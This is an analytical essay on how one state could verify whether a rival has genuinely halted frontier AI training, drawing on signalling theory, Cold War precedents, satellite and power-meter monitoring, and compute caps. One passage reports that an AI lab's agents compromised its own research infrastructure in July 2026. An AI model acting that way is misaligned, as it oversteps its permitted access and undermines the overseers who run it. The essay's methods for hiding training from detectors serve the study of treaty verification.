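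Andrew Kydd's model of mutual suspicion, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested in the laboratory, includes a similar condition for trust in general. Two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Looking ready to fight is easier for a state than looking harmless. Yoder gives three reasons, all of which matter for a halt.

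Making an honest threat often does the state little harm. A leader who publicly promises to defend an island, and means it, will never face the consequences of breaking the promise. Buying weapons to show determination is expensive, but the weapons are useful if war comes. Honest reassurance, by contrast, usually weakens the state that offers it. If State A stops training AI models, it becomes more exposed to State B and to every other country with a frontier lab. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can prove peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. AI models fail at least the first requirement, since a model that finds software flaws can help to repair them or to exploit them.

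Public promises are less reliable here as well. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they have less reason to punish one who breaks a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which breaking such assurances did less political damage than abandoning threats, or none. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which the damage was large enough to make assurances believable. An American president who ended a halt to stay ahead of China might well gain votes.

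Yoder's second reason is that a rising state has a motive to behave well until it is strong. In the early 2000s China cooperated with most American-led institutions, as either a friendly China or a hostile but still weak one would have done. The same doubt applies to any promise State A makes while it is pulling ahead.

A real halt, however, shrinks State A's lead each month, so State B has less to fear from State A's future intentions and more time to find out what they are. While it lasts, a halt is better reassurance than most of the gestures in Yoder's article. If State A halted briefly and then raced ahead, State B would again face a rising rival.

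The third reason is that states disagree about some issues and not others, and an observer often can't tell which issue explains an action. China's claims in the South China Sea might come from national pride, which matters little to the United States, or from a wish to control shipping routes, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims will attribute its unfriendly actions to whatever its rival cares about least. Suppose State A stops training general-purpose models but keeps training a computer security model, which it says will protect hospitals. If State B's main fear is cyberattack, as Beijing's seems to have been in 2026, it should give little weight to the halted models and judge State A by the one still in training.

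Some governments will race openly. Yoder notes that in models of reassurance, the greediest states generally pursue their aims openly because they prefer immediate gains to a better chance of gains later. State B will have more difficulty identifying governments that are ambitious enough to race but patient enough to hide it.

### When the prize is decisive power

Patell and Guest consider an extreme case, in which the United States will acquire AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. They ask how it could convince those countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, and conclude that it could not do so through sunk or installment costs.

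For example, suppose an attack by State B would cost State A 20, and dominating State B would be worth 80 to an aggressive State A and nothing to a restrained one. State A can try to prevent the attack by throwing away a sum of money. A restrained State A will throw away up to 20 to avoid the attack. An aggressive State A will throw away up to 100, because it would avoid the attack and also gain the 80 from domination. Any sum large enough to stop an aggressive State A from pretending to be restrained is therefore more than a restrained State A would throw away. Paying in installments doesn't help, because an aggressive State A would treat them as part of the price of domination.

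Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what State A will want to do later. If the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded 80, even an aggressive government would keep it. Both types of government would then make and keep the promise, so State B could be safe without learning which type it faced. But because of the power-shift problem, a penalty set today might look trivial later.

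Patell and Guest explicitly leave out the option of not developing powerful AI, so State B would need to check their conclusions before applying them to a halt. A halt changes two of their assumptions. In their model, spending money hurts both types equally, but a pause in training hurts a racing government more. Their model also assumes that State A gets powerful AI however much it spends, whereas a halt would keep it from getting that AI. If a long halt cut State A's chance of domination from certainty to one in ten, the expected value of domination would fall from 80 to 8. A racing government that actually halted to hide its aim would therefore lose most of what the deception was meant to protect.

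The argument against sunk costs therefore still applies to anything that leaves the capability intact. A racing government might willingly compensate shareholders, lose customers and build new testing laboratories. The argument also applies to short pauses if State A can resume with nearly all of its lead.

With the same numbers, a threat from State B can also spoil the evidence. If a racing State A faces an attack that would inflict a loss of 20, it does better to halt and keep its small remaining chance, worth 8. It halts for as long as the threat is believable, so State B gets the halt it wanted but learns nothing about State A's motive. An unthreatened halt is therefore better evidence of State A's intentions than one that follows an ultimatum.

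The type-shift problem, that leaders change or change their minds, also limits what a halt can prove. In Patell and Guest's model State B holds back only if

chance that State A turns aggressive ≤ cost of attacking ÷ cost of being dominated

If State B would lose 20 units by attacking and 100 by being dominated, it can tolerate up to a 20% chance of being dominated. If State A has a 3% chance each month of turning aggressive, the cumulative chance passes 20% in the eighth month. A sacrifice State A makes now can't prove what a future leader will want, but it can limit what that leader inherits. If a new leader would first have to spend nine months rebuilding, State B would have up to nine months to notice the rebuilding.

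Patell and Guest suggest two stronger devices. One is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that State A loses if it breaks its promise. Their most practical version puts American chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The size of the deposit is hard to set, and a fixed return date would let an aggressive government wait until it had its property back. It might also try to take the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same moment as its victim, before the host could destroy the chips.

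Escrow would have to be stricter to signal a halt. A racing government can train a model on chips abroad as easily as on chips at home, so State A would have to give up remote use of the chips or limit it to inference. That would be a better signal because it is a bigger sacrifice.

The other device is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes the forbidden conduct impossible or nearly so. Patell and Guest consider building AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, but they find several obstacles. Nobody knows how to make such refusals dependable, a system might help build a successor without the same limits, and even a well-behaved system might invent things that someone could turn into weapons. A government that halts development avoids these problems for new models by not training them, but it still has to deal with the dangerous models it already has.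 State B would also need to know that State A had no secret data centre, which Patell and Guest count among the hardest things to verify.

They also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures as drastic as escrow today. But State B may not need them. It is uncertain whether AI can bring decisive power, whether State A would gain it first and whether State A would abuse it. Patell and Guest point out that under such uncertainty a government only needs to be confident enough not to attack, which takes much less than proof.

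### What State A could give up

If a halt works as a signal because it gives up capability, State B should judge each sacrifice by how much capability it removes and how quickly State A could get it back. Most of these sacrifices have no precedent among governments, so the ranking below is deduced from how labs work. It goes from the smallest loss for a racing government to the largest.

| What State A gives up | What a racing government would lose | How State A could recover it |
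|---|---|---|
| A model's release date | Nothing, or less than nothing if the delay frees chips for training | Release the model the next day |
| Revenue | Little, since a state can pay a lab's bills | Use public money at once and win customers back over months |
| Model weights, by deleting them | A finished model, if no copy survives | Restore a hidden copy in hours or retrain in months |
| Chip orders | Little at first, then a growing share of its future compute | Order again and wait months or years |
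| The research team | Judgement that nobody wrote down | Rehire some people in weeks and others never |
| Chips, by sending them into foreign custody | The use of those chips from the first day | Persuade the host, use force or buy replacements |
| Its lead | The advantage it seized the lab to keep | Outpace State B all over again |

Deleting the weights belongs near the middle of the list, even though it looks like the most final act, because State B couldn't tell whether State A had kept a copy. Even if State A kept none, it would need only time and computing power to train the model again, provided it still had the data, staff and chips. A halting government may still want to delete the weights so that no one can steal them, but it shouldn't expect the deletion alone to convince anyone.

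Cancelling a chip order sets a racing government back only if someone else gets the chips. State B should therefore check whether the manufacturer has sold them to a foreign customer or whether another ministry in State A has quietly taken over the contract. If China cancelled orders for foreign chips, that would be even weaker evidence of a halt, because Beijing has blocked Nvidia chips before.

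Dispersing the team would hurt a racing government badly, but a halting one may also refuse to do it because it fears the work would move abroad. So if State A keeps its researchers, State B should not treat this as a sign of racing. Because a badly run lab also loses people, a departure is evidence of a halt only if State A deliberately allowed it, for instance by releasing researchers from their contracts and letting them take jobs outside frontier AI.

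The value of chips in foreign custody as evidence of a halt depends on how many chips State A has left. Suppose it sends away all the chips from the seized lab, which use 2 gigawatts. If it had no others, it could train nothing large, but if it had already pooled 10 gigawatts of chips from labs across the country, including this one, it would still have 8 gigawatts of them.

State A could recover even its lead if it restarted fast enough. But it would have to compete for that lead with State B, which would have had the whole halt to catch up and prepare.

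When a government gives up several things, the total delay depends on which of them it can replace at the same time. Suppose replacing the chips would take nine months, rebuilding the team six, and retraining a deleted model three. State A could hire while it waited for the chips, but it would need both before it could retrain the model, so giving up all three would delay it by twelve months rather than eighteen. Giving up the team and the weights but keeping the chips would delay it by nine. A government designing a believable halt should start with whatever takes longest to replace, and a rival should look there first.

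### Gorbachev's force cuts

In his *Speech to the United Nations* in December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings.

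The cut of half a million men, about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, was weaker evidence than it looked. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that a shortage of recruits was already making it hard to maintain the forces at their existing size, so a Soviet Union that still hoped to intimidate Western Europe might have made much the same cut. Removing the tank divisions was stronger evidence, because a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed tanks and river-crossing units close to the border, while a purely defensive army could have spared many of them. Arnold Horelick, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed*, said at the time that the divisions and their 5,000 tanks mattered more to him than the half-million men.

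American officials were slow to draw the same conclusion. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) presents documents from both sides that show Washington was unprepared. A few weeks before the speech, American intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts with NATO. Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told senators on the day of the speech that anyone who had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier would have been called crazy. He said it had been hard to get a hearing even for a cut a tenth that size.

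The Pentagon worried about being fooled. The Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (1988) reported that military officials feared NATO's members would relax and spend less on defence. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, thought Gorbachev's speech was largely rhetorical and opposed an early summit. In April 1989, analysts in the intelligence agencies were still divided over whether Gorbachev wanted a rest from competition before resuming it or had changed his mind about what the Soviet Union needed. State B would face the same disagreement over whether State A had halted or only paused before a race.

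Physical evidence did much to show what the Soviet army was doing. In October 1989 the National Intelligence Council (1989), which writes joint assessments for the American government, reported that about half the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe and that the withdrawal was real. It also found that the remaining divisions were getting more artillery, with some battalions growing from 18 guns to 24, and that Moscow had not been entirely open about this. The council still expected the result to be a smaller army better suited to defence, with only a limited ability to attack. State B should probably expect a similarly mixed picture from a sincere halt, because State A's army and spy agencies will go on modernising whatever they are allowed to keep.

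Savranskaya and Blanton believe that Washington's suspicion wasted a year in which both sides could have cut nuclear weapons deeply. They are probably right that a deal was available, though they rely on Soviet documents that Scowcroft did not have. State B can learn more from how long the proof took. The withdrawal was public and involved thousands of tanks that satellites could photograph, but American intelligence still needed ten months to report that it was half complete.

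Another way to judge such offers comes from Bowen (2021), whose *Getting Your Message Across* examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States. He argues that American officials believed those in which Soviet leaders had risked their own political position, usually by defying the army or other powerful groups at home. In his judgment, American officials read the 1988 cuts correctly but misread a Soviet troop cut in 1956. Gorbachev did take a risk. He kept the full figures from the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to expect resistance from the military.

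That resistance grew and contributed to the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. The opposition made his offer believable, but it also made it less certain that he would stay in power to honour it. If State A's leader halts an AI programme over the objections of the army and the lab's investors, State B should become more confident that the leader is sincere but less confident that they will stay in power. State B should therefore hope that the halt dismantles something a successor would need a long time to rebuild.

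### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. The country then destroyed its stocks. Nixon's decision is closer to an AI halt than Gorbachev's cuts are, because it ended a whole line of weapons development and because a laboratory working on defence can look much like one working on attack.

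Nixon's announcement that the United States would give up germ weapons was a fairly weak signal of peaceful aims, because an aggressive government could have given them up almost as easily as a peaceful one. The United States had a vast nuclear arsenal, and Nixon's advisers doubted that germ weapons added much to it. The country also kept its scientists and defensive laboratories, so it could have produced new stocks far faster than Gorbachev could have rebuilt six tank divisions.

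In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Soviet leaders may have thought that Nixon was lying, or they may have believed him and seen an opportunity. Some evidence suggests that people inside the programme were suspicious. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he kept believing that the Americans had a secret programme until he toured their former sites in late 1991, 22 years after the announcement.

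If the Soviet leaders did believe Nixon, the case shows that a halting government does not always gain by being believed, contrary to what the calculation for the pause assumed. State A gains nothing if State B, once convinced, uses the halt to overtake it in secret. A government that expects this has no reason to send a costly signal, even if it sincerely intends to halt, unless it can also find out what State B is doing.

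## Checking whether training has stopped

State A can truthfully say it has halted the lab after stopping any one of four activities: public model releases, large training runs, smaller experiments and research on algorithms, or the use of the lab's own models for AI research. A government trying to speed up development would willingly give up some of these, so State B has to find out which have stopped before it infers State A's motive.

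### Four meanings of a halt

A government trying to speed up development would lose almost nothing by banning releases, because a lab's best models may never have been on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, but public evidence also supports it, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

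People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A lab that did so would drop out of public rankings while its models kept improving. State B should therefore treat the lab's best public model as a lower bound on its capabilities, both before and after a seizure. A government that halted development might also leave older models on sale.

Stopping large training runs hurts a racing government much more, provided that the order covers all of them. OpenAI restricted only some of its training in the summer of 2026, which gives a rough test of this. On 20 July, after finding that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it further restricted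 its new Astra model, which it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the work that OpenAI analysed. If Astra used *A* chips and the other models used *B*, then 0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Total chip use fell by only about 2%, so even a foreign analyst with a perfect record of the company's electricity use would probably have missed the restriction. OpenAI's researchers found other uses for their valuable chips without trying to evade anything, and a seized lab's researchers would probably do the same unless the order forbade it.

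Smaller experiments and work on algorithms make later training runs more efficient, so a lab that continues them during a halt can use the improvements when large runs resume. Suppose half of State A's progress comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. If it stops only the large runs, its pace *a* falls to 0.5. After half a year, its six-month lead shrinks to three months, whereas a complete stop would have eliminated it. State A would realize part of the remaining lead only after training a model with the new methods, which it could start doing as soon as the halt ended.

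Using models inside the lab to do AI research has also become important recently. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later figures from the company, in which agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Because the lab still needs people, a ban on internal use would slow it without stopping it, so a racing government would resist the ban. State B would also struggle to check the ban, because a model writing code for its successor can run on the same chips, in the same way, as one writing code for a customer.

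### What State B can observe from outside

State B will easily find three campuses that draw 2 gigawatts. Data centres of that size usually have cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, all visible in commercial satellite photographs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computing equipment inside could use. According to its *Methodology*, the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time. By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the real share could be between 30% and 79%.

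The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100 chip. With the usual margin of error, the site could use about 120 to 240 megawatts.

These are estimates of what a site could use, and a cooling unit looks much the same from orbit whether the building's chips are busy or idle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are better for tracking construction than activity at a finished site, partly because they can't show how fast the fans are turning. Analysts can also misidentify equipment, as Epoch AI did when it calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building after mistaking its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold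 tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Photographs are a good way to expose false claims about building work. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. State B could use the same method to check a claim that State A had stopped building a fourth campus.

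Thermal satellite images might show whether a data centre hall is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing such images on working data centres. A state with a coastline may be able to avoid detection by putting its computers on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that their heat would spread out too much for satellites to pick up. Satellites once tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant released the water at one point on the surface.

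Electricity readings are the most direct measure of activity, though State B would normally need a source inside the utility or grid operator to get them. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) simulates three AI sites of 200 to 250 megawatts and looks for synchronised swings in their power demand in the kind of data grid operators collect. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) mentions a real case in which investigators traced an oscillation of 14.7 cycles per second on transmission lines to a single data centre.

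The table compares these sources with others that State B could use. The delays are rough judgements, and an intelligence agency with good access could shorten them.

| Source | What it can show | Likely delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, cooling units and generators | Days, or weeks if it is cloudy | Chips, fan speeds and what the chips are doing |
| Thermal images | Whether a hall is giving off heat | Days | The kind of computing, and heat released in deep water |
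| Electricity and cooling demand | How hard a campus is working | Minutes to days, with a source | Who is using the chips and, in slow readings, what for |
| Construction and permits | Planned capacity | Months before a site opens | Changes of plan, and places that don't publish permits |
| Chip purchases | Growth in compute | About three months or more | Where the chips go after the sale |
| Staff movements | Whether a team is dispersing or joining another project | Weeks | Work by AI agents, and people who change tasks without moving |
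| Publications | Topics that researchers are still working on | Months | Anything State A keeps secret |
| Human sources | Orders, purposes and hidden sites | Unpredictable | Whatever the source doesn't know or lies about |
| Intercepts | Instructions, chip rentals and hiring | Hours to months | Well-encrypted messages and private conversations |

Chip records help State B account for chips at sites it hasn't found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

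Smaller data centres are harder to find. Satellite images reliably show those above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100s. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. If State A is hiding its work, even a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s might escape notice, although it would be difficult to conceal.

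### Three explanations for a fall to 1.4 gigawatts

Suppose a source at State A's grid operator reports that the three campuses together now draw 1.4 gigawatts, down from 2. Counting cooling units would not have revealed the drop, because State A hasn't removed any.

If a chip that is switched on but idle uses a quarter as much power as one in training, and a chip doing inference uses two-thirds as much, then the same fall in power use has at least three explanations.

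| Explanation | Before (gigawatts) | After (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Training has stopped | 0.8 training, 1.2 other work | 0.2 idle, 1.2 other work |
| Training chips have switched to inference | 1.8 training, 0.2 other work | 1.2 inference, 0.2 other work |
| Training has moved elsewhere | 0.6 training, 1.4 other work | 1.4 other work here, 0.6 training at other sites |

State B can't tell which of these explanations is right from total power use, because it never knew how much of the original 2 gigawatts went to training. If the lab keeps training and other work in separate halls, good thermal images might help. After a halt, halls that had used 40% of the original power would cool sharply, while after a switch to inference, halls that had used 90% of it would cool slightly. If State A had removed chips, halls that had used 30% of the power would go cold, but they would look the same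 if it had stopped training and switched those chips off.

A power meter at the campus could separate training from inference much better. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference usually has no such rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses a technique from sonar to follow the rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. State B therefore could not use hourly electricity records.

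A 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods. For longer observations, Kimpson and colleagues combined the periods into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. They tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only large variations in the amount of work per cycle helped much. The strongest version hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In trials on a small model, this method required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the same were true of large models, a State A that was racing and used this method on 1.4 gigawatts of chips would make about as much progress as if it trained openly on 0.7 gigawatts.

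The detector has only been tested on simulated data centres. A lab could hide training by putting batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm, or by using training methods that don't keep the chips in step. Some kinds of inference also have a regular cycle and could be mistaken for training. Even when the detector is right, the training might be innocent. During its July pause, for example, OpenAI used most of its remaining Astra-class training to test new safety and security measures. State B would also need State A's permission to install the meter, so this evidence will usually have to come from an inspection agreement.

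If the chips have switched to inference, State B needs to know who is using them. Customers would notice if the lab's public service became faster, cheaper or less restricted. If 1.2 gigawatts of extra inference made no difference to the public service, the most likely users would be State A's own agencies or the lab's research agents. If the research agents were using it, the lab would have stopped training to put more effort into designing its next models.

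If State A has moved the training, activity should increase somewhere else. Satellites reliably find data centres of 10 megawatts, and a new 0.6-gigawatt site would be sixty times that size, so State A might spread the work over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. This is one reason they recommend tracking chips over looking for secret buildings.

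State A could also move the work without building anything. It might order a domestic cloud company to hand over a data centre that is already running. Power use there would barely change, because one user would replace another. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site even when it has measured the site well. To detect the move, State B would need a source inside the cloud company, unless it noticed that the company's other customers had suddenly lost capacity.

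### Why research is harder to check than large runs

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country has stopped restricted AI research. The survey assumes an agreement like the treaty that Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

Eight of the 28 mechanisms deal with covert projects and include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. For example, resident auditors could watch the work, an AI system could screen the lab's code for forbidden research, and employees from different departments could sign statements that none is under way. Five more check what declared chips are doing, and the last three are meant to keep dangerous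 models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, including those last three, aren't verification in the usual sense.

Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements with little preparation. Most checks on chip use need significant research first. For example, inspectors can't yet reliably confirm which data went into a model or prove that monitoring covers everything a chip does. AI code review is closer to existing products, but inspectors would have to be sure it ran every time and nobody could trick it.

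Without an agreement, whether a method needs State A's permission matters more to State B than whether it is ready to use. State B can't place auditors in State A's lab or monitor the chips there unless State A agrees. On a strict count, it could use only four of the 28 methods alone: whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known targets, the search for unknown ones, and sting operations. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. State B could offer informants money and give their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

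Research is hard to detect mainly because it needs little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts, so the 0.6 gigawatts missing from State A's campuses could power 75,000 experiments of that size at once.

State B does have two advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a lab has to test them at a larger scale before it can trust them, and larger tests are easier to notice. Also, only a small number of people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so State B can follow where many of them go and who hires them. Automation threatens the second advantage, because once AI systems can do most of the research, a hidden project will need chips but very few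 people.

State B could also test any models that State A releases during the halt, since an unexplained gain in ability suggests that some development has continued. But the lab may have finished the new model before the seizure and withheld it, and a test of the model's abilities can't show when the lab trained it.

### Signs that a halt is temporary

Construction is the easiest to watch of the things State A might keep ready for a restart. Satellite photographs showed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, and they would also show whether State A was still building. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to double its power to 351 megawatts by early 2028. If Beijing announced a halt and work there continued, Washington would have reason to ask what the new halls were for, although Beijing could plausibly answer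 inference.

Chip deliveries are ambiguous for the same reason. Purchases of fast connections between large groups of chips would reveal more, because Scher and Thiergart point out that text inference can run efficiently over links much too slow for distributed training. If State A keeps buying fast links that its inference work doesn't need, it probably intends to train again.

Leaving idle chips switched on is weaker evidence that the government plans to restart. In the example, the idle chips draw 0.2 gigawatts, which costs about $7 million a month at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is little compared with the data centres involved, which would have cost about $24 billion by Epoch AI's usual figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, so even a government with no plans to restart might not bother to switch the chips off. If it does switch them off and dismantle the links between them, State B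 has better reason to expect a long halt.

State B can also learn from what the lab's staff do during the halt. OpenAI spent its two-week pause strengthening the security and monitoring of its research systems. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could add more security. Pauses of this kind end when the work is finished. If State A's engineers are strengthening the lab's defences and the government has listed conditions for restarting, State B should expect a restart, but it needn't assume that State A was lying about the danger.

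A lab that was still hiring training specialists, preparing new data and running increasingly large experiments would be more worrying, because it could restart training with months of saved-up improvements. State B should look for these preparations early, since the halt would already be over by the time the idle data halls warmed up.

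## Judging a published limit on computing power

State A may publish a limit on its AI development before anyone has had time to check what its data centres are doing. A *compute cap* limits the computing power a lab or country may use in one training run or hold in total. State B can test whether State A stays under a specific number, which it can't do with a promise to "slow down". But State A chooses the number, and if it is racing to develop AI, it will choose one that doesn't slow it down.

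### Four kinds of cap

Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. They measure a chip by how many of these operations it can do per second. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the cap limits | Example | What a racing government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | No run above 10²⁷ operations | Buy more chips, improve its methods and train many smaller models |
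| Total chips held | No more than 2 million H100-equivalents in the country | Use every chip it has for training |
| Growth | Total chips may double once a year at most | Keep training while its compute grows more slowly |
| Who may use large clusters | Only licensed users may run more than 10,000 chips together | Give the licence to its own project |

Experts disagree widely about where to set a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which only four gave numbers. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and also limit processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other to 10²⁰, roughly the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. A third would ban runs above 10²⁵. The strictest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial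 Superintelligence* (2025), would ban runs above 10²⁴ and monitor those above 10²².

### Checking a cap on training runs

State B can estimate the size of a run from four numbers:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that labs often use for training. Suppose State A's lab had planned to train a model on 500,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

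500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷

If State A then caps runs at 10²⁷ operations, the lab must stop this one after 58 days. State B could watch for a half-gigawatt training run that lasts longer, but it would have to guess the utilisation. The run would reach the cap on day 46 at 50% utilisation and on day 77 at 30%, so State B might have to wait a month after a breach to be sure it had happened.

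Estimates of a run's size also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, which implies that the chips run at either their full 16-bit speed or about half their full 8-bit speed. Unless State A explains how it counts operations, two honest analysts' estimates of the same run could differ by a factor of two.

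Lower caps are harder to check from outside. State A has 2 gigawatts of chips, about 2 million H100-equivalents. If it ran them all at 40% utilisation, it would take about two weeks to reach 10²⁷ operations, three and a half hours to reach 10²⁵ and 21 minutes to reach 10²⁴. State B would need continuous monitoring to catch a breach as short as the last two.

State A could also escape the cap by splitting a run. It might train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations, save the weights, and start a "new" run of the same size from them. Each run would be below the cap, but the final model would have been trained with 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations. If the cap applied to each site separately, the three campuses could share one run. State A might also count only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and ignore the post-training that makes it useful. Scher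 and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from post-training and from running models that already exist. MIRI's draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of older models. The simplest protection against splitting is to add up all the computing that went into a model, including the computing used to train any earlier model it was built from.

### What State A should specify

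For State B to take the cap seriously, State A's announcement would have to cover six things:

- The number, with its unit and the type of arithmetic. A cap on chips should limit their combined processing speed, because otherwise State A could replace old chips with faster ones.
- What counts towards it. State A should say whether it includes post-training, small experiments, military data centres and chips that it rents abroad.
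- The starting inventory, listed by site and type of chip. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that each navy had to scrap, so a rival knew which ones to look for.
- The expiry date, or the condition that ends the cap and who decides when State A has met it.
- Who can raise it. If one minister can do so with a letter, State B may hear about the change only after the run has finished. A vote in the legislature would give it some warning.
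- The penalty for a breach. A fine would mean little after a seizure, since the government would be paying itself. State A would need to risk something it can't simply take back, such as chips in foreign custody.

A precise cap can still be worthless as a signal if it is set too high. If State A's largest planned run is 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations and the cap is 5 × 10²⁷, a racing government gives up nothing today. If its runs double in size every six months, it will reach the cap in about nine months, so a cap that expires after six would never affect it. Both a halting and a racing government could easily announce such a limit, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A cap of 10²⁷ would force State A to shrink its planned run by about 41%. State B should calculate that reduction from what the lab was doing before the seizure, because State A could invent a larger plan and then claim credit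 for cutting it.

### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

A cap that limits a lab at first will limit it less as the lab learns to do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual measure of this, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third, a run of 10²⁷ operations can do what once took 3 × 10²⁷.

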